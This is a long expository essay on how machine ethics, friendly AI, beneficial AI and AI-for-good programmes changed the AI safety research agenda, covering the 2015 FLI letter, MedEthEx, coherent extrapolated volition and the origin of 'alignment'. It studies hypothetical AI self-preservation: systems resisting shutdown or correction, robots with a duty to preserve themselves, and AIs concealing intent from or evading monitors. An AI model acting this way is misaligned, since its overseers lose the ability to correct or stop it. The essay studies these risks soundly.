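# How "beneficial AI" programmes have changed the AI safety research agenda

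## The four programmes and what it means to redirect research

AI safety is research that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it is technical work on methods to stop AI systems from doing harm their builders didn't intend. Since about 2001, several groups have described the purpose of AI research in positive terms, as making machines ethical, friendly, beneficial or socially useful, and each has sought people, money and attention for that purpose. These programmes may have expanded the technical work, reduced it or left it largely unchanged. Their effects may differ, because different people ran them and wanted researchers to do different things.

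### Machine ethics, friendly AI, beneficial AI and AI for good

Machine ethics is research on building machines that make or follow moral judgments. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in a 1987 article for AI Magazine. He argued that intelligent machines will carry values whether or not anyone means them to, and suggested a discipline to study those values, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The field took shape in autumn 2005 at a symposium of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, and the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson became its leading advocates. They promised machines that would behave acceptably toward people, and also hoped for some progress in ethical theory. AI researchers and philosophers were to work together. The symposium papers that AAAI (2005)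 lists include one on a mobile robot with utilitarian principles and another on putting two ethical theories into software.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and the institute gave its purpose on its tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined the term by outward behaviour, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It set no upper limit on the good from success or the damage from failure. The institute meant to do much of the work itself, but it also wanted other AI projects to build in the basic features early. Its short introduction, *What is Friendly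 AI?* (KurzweilAI, 2001), estimated that the extra effort would be small compared with that of creating AI. The institute later turned from trying to build such a system to studying the safety problems that one would pose, though *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) could not date the shift exactly. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

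Beneficial AI began in January 2015 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had started the year before. FLI held a conference and issued an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Yudkowsky and the founders of DeepMind. The letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories thought the eradication of disease and poverty conceivable. They expected mainstream AI researchers to do much of the work, with help from economists, lawyers and philosophers.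 Later that year, FLI awarded grants to 37 teams. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, described FLI's mission as including "developing optimistic visions of the future" as well as safeguarding life.

AI for good is the loosest of the four, a common name for programmes that apply AI to social aims such as health, education and the development goals of the United Nations. It has no single founder. The name was already in use when Michael Witbrock of the AI company Cycorp signed FLI's 2015 letter and gave AI4Good.org as a second affiliation. Its best-known gathering is the AI for Good Global Summit, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, first held in Geneva in 2017. These programmes aim for results outside AI research, such as earlier diagnoses or better harvests. Engineers who already know how to build AI systems do the work with the agencies,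 charities and companies that have a problem to solve, so the programmes don't need specialists in AI safety.

### What counts as technical safety work

Technical safety work means research on methods that keep AI systems from causing harm their developers did not intend. It includes value learning, in which a system uses people's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want, and robustness, the ability to behave well in conditions unlike those of training. It also includes human oversight of AI systems and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

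Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda that accompanied the FLI letter, divided a similar body of work according to how a system can fail. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements still does something unwanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could follow that faulty instruction correctly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers how people can step in once a system is running. Russell and colleagues placed machine ethics under law and ethics, beside liability and privacy. But they allowed that computer models of ethical reasoning might help with validity,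 so a machine ethics project may count as technical safety work if it yields a method for preventing unintended harm.

The shutdown problem clearly falls inside the definition. Suppose developers give a task and an off switch to a system that chooses whatever action has the highest expected score. Burden summarises the difficulty, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out. If shutdown scores lower than finishing the task, the system has a reason to resist the switch. If shutdown scores higher, the system has a reason to force someone to press it. Making the two scores equal does not help either. Say, with invented numbers, that a careful plan and shutdown each score 10, while a gamble scores 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the same average as the careful plan. But if the system can force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails, the gamble averages 15, and the system takes the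 risk. No developer wants any of these outcomes, and a solution would have little use except to prevent them.

Research on self-driving cars that detect their own failures is a borderline case of AI safety research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, a grant for a project of this kind, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, with a recommended amount of $255,160. Liang observed that a driving system that performs well in most conditions may still perform arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster, and that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions no longer hold. He proposed to train models for a range of possible conditions, choose the one whose worst case is least bad, and add tests that run during operation and trigger a fallback when an assumption fails. The project meets the definition because a crash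 is harm that no developer intended. But a car maker needs the same detector to sell cars, and would presumably pay for one even if nobody had ever spoken of AI safety.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early count of the field's money, uses a narrower definition. It covers only organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far beyond human ability destroys humanity or its prospects. It omits mainstream computer science on verification and control, whose relevance and budgets are hard to assess. It would therefore include the funding for a failure detector built on an FLI grant, but not for the same detector built by a car maker.

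Alignment research overlaps a good deal with technical safety work, but they are not the same thing. Burden considers a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner and harm everybody else. Other authors speak of the developers' or users' intentions instead.

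### Four ways a programme can affect research

Broadening means that a programme brings new people, money or problems into technical safety work without reducing what was already there. For example, a statistics professor might take up failure detection because a grant makes it possible. Dilution means that a smaller share of the work called safety addresses safety problems, whether the amount of work on those problems rises, falls or stays the same.

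Relabelling occurs when researchers use the programme's terms to describe work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, contributed to FLI's grants and afterwards became somewhat more worried that researchers would write proposals that address safety only in name and carry on as before. Displacement is the movement of money, people or attention from technical safety work to something else, as when an interpretability researcher leaves to build software for hospitals.

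Dilution and broadening can occur together. For example, a hypothetical field might start with 10 safety projects, all of which address safety problems, and some years later have 100 projects called safety, of which 40 address safety problems. The share has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent, which is dilution, but the number has quadrupled, which looks like broadening.

Suppose, however, that 15 of the 40 are verification projects that had already been running under another name. The field then started with 25 projects on safety problems, so the real growth is from 25 to 40, and relabelling accounts for half of the apparent gain of 30. The same totals can also conceal displacement. If 2 of the original 10 projects closed because their staff left for other work, the field would still have 40 safety projects at the end, and only a list of project names would reveal the loss. Strictly speaking,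 the programme would not then have broadened the field, because some of the original work would be gone, though it would be odd to call the result a contraction.

How much dilution matters depends on what people use the label for, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the programme did any good. Someone who thinks progress depends on how many researchers work on a problem will be fairly content with the 40. Someone concerned about students or small donors who choose projects by their label will focus on the other 60, because a random pick is now safety work less than half the time.

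### The counterfactual problem

Claiming that a programme changed research means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The comparison is especially difficult for beneficial AI because other plausible causes of growth appeared in the same few years.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. It attracted press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Burden thinks this publicity may have contributed to the rise in research and funding that followed. AI Impacts also dates the field's rapid growth from the book. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, advanced quickly from 2012, with successes in image recognition, Atari games and later Go. Burden partly credits it with attracting talent and money.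 Safety research was largely theoretical before 2014. Deep learning gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and so more scope for experiments.

Companies then began to hire safety researchers. OpenAI started in 2015, and AI Impacts estimated that Google DeepMind had between three and four full-time equivalents in technical safety research at the end of 2016, most of whom had joined late that year. Several key researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Such moves count as growth in spending even if the research stays the same, because a researcher who leaves a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI may cost roughly ten times as much.

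The programme's effect is hard to separate from other causes because the same people were involved in both. Musk praised Bostrom's book, signed FLI's letter, backed its grants and helped to found OpenAI. Bostrom also signed the letter. A sceptic could argue that the letter only publicly stated a concern that the book had already spread, and that the companies would have hired safety researchers anyway. A defender could reply that the programme gave machine learning professors funding and a respectable reason to hold workshops on safety, which a philosopher's book did not. Both accounts fit the timing, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

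Three checks give partial evidence of whether a programme redirected research. If a line of research was already growing before 2015, beneficial AI programmes cannot have started it. Researchers can also compare areas that a programme funded with similar areas that it did not. Finally, a funder can ask which projects would have gone ahead without its money. Open Philanthropy's staff tried this with the FLI grants and were not confident of their answers. Claims that a programme drew people away from technical safety work need the same check, because an engineer who builds a crop-disease detector has left that work only if they would otherwise have done some.

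Machine ethics and friendly AI both began before deep learning became widespread and before the publicity of 2014, so there are fewer other explanations for the changes in research that followed them. But so few people worked on these subjects then that it is hard to separate a programme's influence from that of one or two individuals.

### Kinds of record

Eight kinds of record bear on the question, and they measure rather different things.

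| Record | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | The founders' aims, and the problems they thought worth solving | Whether anyone took up the problems |
| Conference programmes and agendas | Which topics and people came together | Whether participants changed their research afterwards |
| Grant lists | Sums, recipients and proposed topics | Whether the recipients would have done the work anyway |
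| Lines of technical descent | Whether a current method draws on a programme's earlier work or people | Whether someone else would soon have found the method |
| Spending totals | The size and make-up of self-described safety work over time | Work under other names, and how much of a rise is higher pay |
| Reviews of AI for good projects | What the projects work on and what they achieve | What the same people and money would have done otherwise |
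| Official statements | The priorities that governments and companies profess | Budgets and daily practice |
| Co-authorship and citation networks | How closely safety and ethics researchers work together | Why they do or do not |

Several of these records depend on someone sorting projects into safety and other work, often from a title or an abstract. AI Impacts sorted the FLI grants by their abstracts and warned that some might be in the wrong category. Applicants also write abstracts for the funder, before doing the research, so they have an incentive to use the funder's vocabulary. This makes relabelling hardest to detect in abstracts, which are the easiest documents to count. Finished papers are better evidence of what a project did, but they appear years later, and readers cannot tell from even a good paper on failure detection whether its author would have written it without the grant.

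## Founding texts of machine ethics and friendly AI

The founders of machine ethics and of friendly AI both wanted to stop machines from harming people, but they gave researchers different problems to work on. The machine ethicists wanted programs that could choose the right action in a particular case and give a reason for it. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would keep serving people's interests while it rewrote its own code, even if its programmers had made mistakes. His problem is closer to technical safety work, but the machine ethicists built small working systems and his early papers contained none.

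### Machine ethics and a medical adviser

*The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reports that participants at the 2005 symposium compared ways to build an ethical machine. The Andersons' first reason for pursuing the field was to prevent harm. They argued in 2007 that self-driving cars, household robots and the armed vehicles that the US Army was then developing could all hurt people unless designers gave them an ethical component. They also thought that public fear might halt AI research. They preferred machine ethics to giving up dangerous technologies, the course that the computer scientist Bill Joy had recommended in 2000.

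The Andersons relied on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers have constrained it, like a lift whose doors reopen when they touch someone. An explicit one contains ethical principles and uses them to decide what to do. The Andersons wanted the explicit kind because it could justify its decisions and apply its principles in situations nobody had foreseen. Much ordinary safety engineering produces only the implicit kind.

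The Andersons began with act utilitarianism, a theory that is easy to compute. It holds that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone it affects. Their algorithm multiplies three numbers for each person: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 down to −2), its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care robot is deciding whether to play music. One resident would certainly enjoy it mildly for two hours, which scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Another has a one-in-four chance of hating it for the same two hours, which scores −2 × 2 × 0.25 = −1. The total is 1 and silence scores 0, so the robot plays the music. The Andersons considered this theory inadequate because it can justify sacrificing one person for the benefit of others and ignores what people deserve.

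Anderson, Anderson and Armen drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described ethics as a set of prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one outweighs them. Such a theory needs a way to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and they used machine learning to find one. *MedEthEx* presented their system as an adviser for health workers. It dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment, where the worker can accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good.

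The researchers described each case by how far each action would satisfy or violate each duty, and used ethicists' judgments as the right answers. The system used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. It started with a rule under which every action was preferable to every other, and refined it until it gave the right answers in training. Four training cases were enough to produce a rule that covered the rest of the 18 possible combinations of duties. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a great deal of good. For example, a patient who turns down a life-saving antibiotic out of settled religious conviction has decided autonomously, so the worker should accept the refusal. If the patient turns it down out of an irrational fear of medicines,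 the worker should try again to change the patient's mind.

The Andersons modelled this method on the work of John Rawls, as they explained in their Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. Rawls proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree. MedEthEx also mixes top-down and bottom-up approaches, a distinction that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote the 2009 book *Moral Machines*, helped to draw. In a top-down approach, programmers choose an ethical theory and the machine applies it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its ethics from examples. For MedEthEx, the Andersons chose the duties and let the program learn how to rank them.

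MedEthEx produced a real result, but on a very small problem. Ethicists already agreed on the answers, and people had to supply the scores. The system only gave advice, so the experiment could not test whether a machine with its own goals would follow the rule. The Andersons kept the problem small on purpose. In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that most people had thought machine ethics was science fiction. He and Susan Anderson kept to immediate, practical concerns in the hope of persuading them otherwise. They later worked on a robot meant to determine when to override an elderly patient's wishes. This is closer to a safety method because the robot itself acts on the result.

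### Goals that can be corrected

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky divided the problem of building a friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what is right, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to friendly AI. He considered theorising about content great fun, but worse than useless without a theory of acquisition and structure. As a working assumption, he left most questions about what is good to individuals, and held that the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain or death and try to fulfil people's requests.

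Structure is hard to get right because of how a goal-directed system assigns value. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a system values action A at 14.81 points more than not doing A. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the system learns that the event no longer leads to A, the event loses that value and the system stops pursuing it as an intermediate goal. But the top-level goal doesn't get its value from anything else, so in a simple design nothing the system learns about the world can correct it. If the programmers get that goal wrong, the system has a reason to resist their attempts to fix it.

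Yudkowsky imagined four conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its parents and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI refuses correction because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. The second has a patch that makes the programmer's satisfaction its real goal, so it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The third treats instructions as evidence of what a sane programmer means. It accepts the correction, but it has already turned the American Midwest into copies. The fourth knows that its goals have been wrong before, so it weighs a ten-second delay against the possible damage and asks the programmer before acting.

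Some of Yudkowsky's proposals were close to ordinary engineering. One was a flight recorder, a precise log of every input to a system running on fully predictable hardware, from which programmers could reconstruct the system's exact state at any past moment. An AI that had turned against its programmers would probably hide the fact, and without a log they might never find the moment when it decided to. With a log, the AI would have to deceive every inspection tool anyone ever built. Yudkowsky expected a full check to take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole existence. A version that needed less computing would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record it could not alter. He conceded that this would work only if the wish to conceal something showed up in the summary before the concealment began.

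### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, returned to the question of what a friendly AI should do. By volition he meant, roughly, what a person would choose with better knowledge. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instruction and failed to help him. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to work out what humanity would want in this sense, in roughly these steps:

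1. The AI forms a model of each person's mind, from a complete reading of the brain or an approximation.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded, the AI does not count it as Fred's volition.
3. It predicts how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms their values alone.
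4. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
5. It looks for agreement, and weighs the strength and clarity of wishes as well as their number. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.
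6. It acts where it finds agreement, and demands more agreement to steer people toward a particular future than to prevent something. If the predictions are too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.
7. It asks what procedure people would want in place of this one, and replaces itself accordingly.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point for finding out what solution people want, so he did not simply let the AI grant each individual's wishes. Any mistake in the rules between individuals would then be permanent, whereas a collective procedure could still choose an individual one later. Within two days he decided that the rules on influence in step 6 might make it too hard to agree on something better. He left the correction in the text and added that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He also considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted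 outcome and answer yes or no, but he was not sure the theory would require one.

This gives researchers little guidance. Most of the difficulty lies in predicting what people would want, and Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI does "something complicated" at that step. He didn't want researchers to start with this problem, which he ranked below designing a goal framework that would not wipe out humanity by accident. An AI that sought rewards from a button, for example, might do so by filling the solar system with ever larger records of its score. He warned that arguments about what a friendly AI should want were "easy, fun, and distracting".

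Friendly AI researchers soon began to use the vocabulary of machine ethics. Tarleton (2010), in a report that shares the main title *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, described that proposal as an approach to machine ethics. The label came six years after the idea, so it is not evidence that the idea came from machine ethics.

### Yampolskiy's argument for safety engineering

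In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy rejected machine ethics in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, calling attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while they improved themselves. In a later interview, MIRI's *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he argued that people who hand moral decisions to machines will not be able to take that power back and have no way to punish a machine that decides badly. He wanted designers to treat an AI system as a product and ask whether it strictly follows its specification. A drone that fires at will has to judge which people are enemies worth killing, but a person keeps that judgment if the drone only finds possible targets and waits for the person to fire.

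Machine ethicists have a good answer to part of Yampolskiy's objection. He was objecting to what Moor called full ethical agents, machines that deliberate about right and wrong much as a person does. In an interview (Anderson and colleagues), Susan Anderson said that the Andersons try to build only explicit ethical agents, which should serve people and respect their rights. The Andersons had already argued in 2007 that a machine can do the right thing, and cite a principle for it, without the free will that moral responsibility requires. A drone's software also involves ethical choices even when a person decides whether to fire, because somebody still has to decide whom the drone will flag. Yampolskiy acknowledged that his example was not clear-cut.

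The disagreement over self-preservation is sharper. Michael Anderson believes that a robot has a duty to maintain itself, and that this should sometimes come before less pressing duties to its user. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, think it is dangerous to build machines that value their own survival for its own sake. Both views can allow a care robot to recharge before it fetches the newspaper, since it cannot help anyone with a flat battery. They differ when people want to switch the robot off for good. If its user no longer wants its help, a robot that maintains itself only to be useful has no further reason to resist, but one with a separate duty to itself still does. If that robot is powerful enough, its designers have to hope that it ranks its duties correctly.

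Yampolskiy wrote that paper, published in 2013, with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and they changed the proposal. They still complained that most machine ethics papers only argued about which school of ethics to program, and they objected that the field discussed machines of roughly human ability or below. But they also rejected external constraints as a lasting solution. They argued that a machine far more capable than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that people could offer in trade. Unless human well-being were among its own goals, it would outcompete people for matter and energy. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore wanted systems that have human-friendly values from the beginning and can prove that they keep them through thousands of generations of self-improvement.

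Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that nobody knew how to do this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, and they feared that it might stop an AI from proving the safety of its successors. As a stopgap, they suggested confining the AI and asking it only safe questions. For instance, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask which to test first. A wrong answer would waste three years, and an answer of one bit per option leaves little room for a hidden message. They also wanted boards of experts to review AI research, as boards already do for medical research, and to restrict projects that might lead to general intelligence.

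This agenda contains far more technical safety work than the Andersons' does, but it again raises the question of which values to build in. In an interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy said that human values were too inconsistent and changeable to program into a machine, and that fully autonomous machines could never be safe. That is hard to reconcile with the challenge he issued with Fox. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, thought that safety engineering and building in values were complementary. He argued that safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but that fully autonomous machines with general intelligence would have to want what people want. He and Yampolskiy could have recommended much the same research for the systems of the time.

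### Muehlhauser and Helm's argument for a theory of value

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used the term "machine ethics" for their own side of this dispute. They asked readers to imagine a Golem Genie that will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. The genie is immensely powerful and takes its instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everybody. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground.

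Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules would not help much either. A sufficiently powerful machine would try to get around a rule outside its goals. A rule inside its goals, such as a ban on harming humans, needs an exact definition of harm, and a definition based on pain raises the same problems as pleasure.

The Andersons' utilitarian algorithm clearly fails this test. MedEthEx is harder to judge, because Muehlhauser and Helm listed Ross's duties among the theories they had no space to examine. They did object to systems that learn ethics from cases, because such a system may pick up an accidental feature of its examples, and a superintelligent machine would create situations unlike any of them. They cited an army program that supposedly learned to detect tanks but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be apocryphal, and Yudkowsky could find no first-hand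 report of it, but he considered this type of failure a serious concern in practice. The Andersons avoided the problem by keeping to 18 combinations, few enough to check one by one, but nobody can draw up such a list for a machine that acts freely in the world.

Programmers cannot rely on just asking people what they value. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the others readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that the most promising approach was to extrapolate people's values, as Yudkowsky had proposed. But they left open the main questions of whose values to use, how to extrapolate them, whether the results would converge and whether a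 machine would keep them.

Their argument also assumes that the machine is like a genie, literal-minded and impossible to stop. Any error in such a machine's values is permanent, so its makers need a very good theory of value. If people can still interrupt and correct the machine, they can start with a rough theory. Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser differed mainly over whether safe machines would remain correctable by design, or whether researchers also had to prepare for machines that nobody could stop.

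Colin Allen, Wallach's co-author, had a more practical objection to Yudkowsky's approach. In 2012 he commented on an essay about friendly AI in which Yudkowsky told designers to choose the right target and make sure that the system aims at it. Allen thought this was as unhelpful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He complained that Yudkowsky had cited nothing later than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. He also pointed out that the risks might be quite different depending on whether superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars or military robots. This is a fair criticism of friendly AI as a research programme, which had offered few experiments that anybody could run, but it does not address the worry that a method tested on small cases will fail in a much more capable machine.

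Despite their dispute, both sides sought reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for the agreement of principle and intuition. The Andersons looked for it in ethicists' opinions about real medical decisions. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted an AI to serve the values that people in general would hold in reflective equilibrium, and hoped that a future procedure could identify them.

### From friendly AI to alignment

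By January 2013, the term "friendly AI" had some recognition outside MIRI. Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* then quoted a passage on it from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook reports Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start and allow for flaws in their own designs. Russell therefore knew the idea before he and MIRI settled on another word for it.

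Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled, after a brief conversation with Yudkowsky, that in 2014 Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for the term "the Friendly AI problem", and that neither liked Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem". MIRI first used the new word publicly in its December 2014 research agenda, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

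It gradually became clear that Russell and MIRI meant different things by "alignment". Russell, who also spoke of "value alignment", meant that an AI should have good goals and defer to people. MIRI meant any technical means to a good outcome, including confinement and limits on what a system can do. MIRI's usage was closer to Yudkowsky's original definition of friendly AI, which referred only to a system's outward behaviour.

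MIRI's usage then narrowed. In its agenda of July 2016, "aligned" was short for "aligned with the interests of the operators". According to Bensinger, the rise of deep learning had persuaded MIRI that coherent extrapolated volition was unrealistic for a first powerful AI. Bensinger says progress was too fast to settle the details, and the successful systems were much harder to analyse and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI's researchers wanted, as a first step, an AI that people could aim at a limited task, monitor and correct. Their example was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without strange or disruptive side effects, which involves most of the technical difficulty but almost no moral philosophy. Nate Soares, who was also at MIRI, skimmed Bensinger's account and found that it did not quite match his memory. The change in wording between the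 two agendas is therefore better established than the reasons for it.

The term "AI safety" became broad for a different reason. Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed "AI safety engineering" as the name of a new field concerned with machines of human ability and above. But in his interview, Yampolskiy judged safety by whether a product follows its specification, a standard that applies equally to a car or a medical scanner. Computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is possible can accept that standard. As a result, a university can have a large safety programme in which nobody studies systems that resist correction. Critics of the mainstream success of "AI safety" can reasonably call this dilution. Its defenders can reply that research on reliability also prevents unintended harm, and that researchers drawn in by work on cars may later take up the harder problems.

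Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky had a similar worry about the word "alignment". Yudkowsky feared that if it came to mean only doing what some stakeholder wants, idealistic young researchers would conclude that the field existed to make AI useful to powerful people. Bensinger, however, saw an advantage in the narrow meaning because it makes clear that someone could use an obedient AI to do harm. Yudkowsky's early work also supports the narrow meaning. In 2004 he asked researchers to stop arguing about the ideal future and solve the technical problem first, and the strawberry task follows that advice more closely than coherent extrapolated volition did.

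## Conference programmes and the research agendas they issued

In January 2015, FLI brought the founders of friendly AI and several machine ethicists together with some of the best-known researchers in mainstream AI for a long weekend in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter and a list of research priorities. FLI held two more conferences in the series, in 2017 and 2019. The programmes indicate how much time the organisers gave technical safety work compared with economics, law and speculation about the future. The written agendas are better evidence of a change in research direction, because they name problems that other researchers could take up and readers can compare them with the agendas published just before and after.

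### The Puerto Rico conference

According to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, 79 people took part and Jaan Tallinn paid for the meeting. The scientific organising committee had eleven members, including Russell, three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky, Soares, Muehlhauser and Katja Grace came from MIRI. The machine ethicists included Wendell Wallach and James Moor. Economists, lawyers and a few technology executives also came. The institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI*, also has entries for doctoral students who later became prominent in safety research, such as Viktoriya Krakovna (statistics), Owain Evans (philosophy) and Paul Christiano (theoretical computer science).

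The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the full programme. After a morning of overview talks, the conference held four three-hour sessions on the economic effects of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the possibility of an intelligence explosion (rapid and sustained self-improvement by an AI), and law and ethics. None was specifically about technical safety methods. The session on the intelligence explosion came closest, since the organisers asked whether friendly AI was feasible and how people might contain a dangerous system. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

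Counting sessions by title would give technical safety a score of zero, which is too low. In the session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom discussed future research on the safety of superintelligence, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. In the law and ethics session, the organisers asked how to make autonomous systems do what people want, which is at least as much an engineering question as a legal one.

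The organisers also scheduled discussion of when human-level AI might arrive separately from discussion of what it would do, leaving everything about machines' goals and ethics to the later session. A researcher who thought talk of superintelligence was silly could spend the morning on the prospects for human-level AI without having to take a position on the danger.

Tegmark chose hopeful language partly to end an argument about how much people should fear AI. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, quoted in a SuperSummary study guide, he recalled wanting to move the conversation "from worrying to working" and to agree on research projects that people could start straight away. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, had already written that the most interesting question about AI was what to do about it. He called his outlook "mindful optimism" and argued, as GeekWire reported, that AI would not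 be beneficial without safety measures that nobody had yet developed.

The hopeful wording was also a defence against critics who had called the research agenda "anti-AI", a description Russell and colleagues rejected in their conclusion. Even so, in December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, accused the programme's supporters of Luddite paranoia. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that he had misread an altruistic concern with making AI safe and beneficial.

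Hopeful language makes the programme's effect harder to measure. Almost any AI researcher can agree that AI should be beneficial, so the thousands of signatures on the open letter are weak evidence that the signatories meant to work on safety.

### The research priorities, heading by heading

The letter was short and left the detail to the accompanying research priorities. János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI contributed much of the first draft of the priorities, and commenters included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Muehlhauser of MIRI. Russell and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had so far concentrated on techniques without regard to their purpose, and that work on social benefit significantly expanded the field.

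The research priorities document lists 17 topics. Four are on economics, five on law and ethics, and four on making near-term systems robust. The last four are the same robustness topics, repeated in a second part on the long term. Nine topics are therefore outside technical safety work, but the eight on robustness, which are more or less within it, take up most of the text.

Under economics, Russell and colleagues asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, which markets AI might disrupt, which policies would help people who lose their work, and whether GDP would still measure prosperity in a heavily automated economy. They also asked why some groups, such as past aristocrats, have flourished without working when unemployment makes many people unhappy. A good answer to that last question would be very important, but it would not make AI systems safer.

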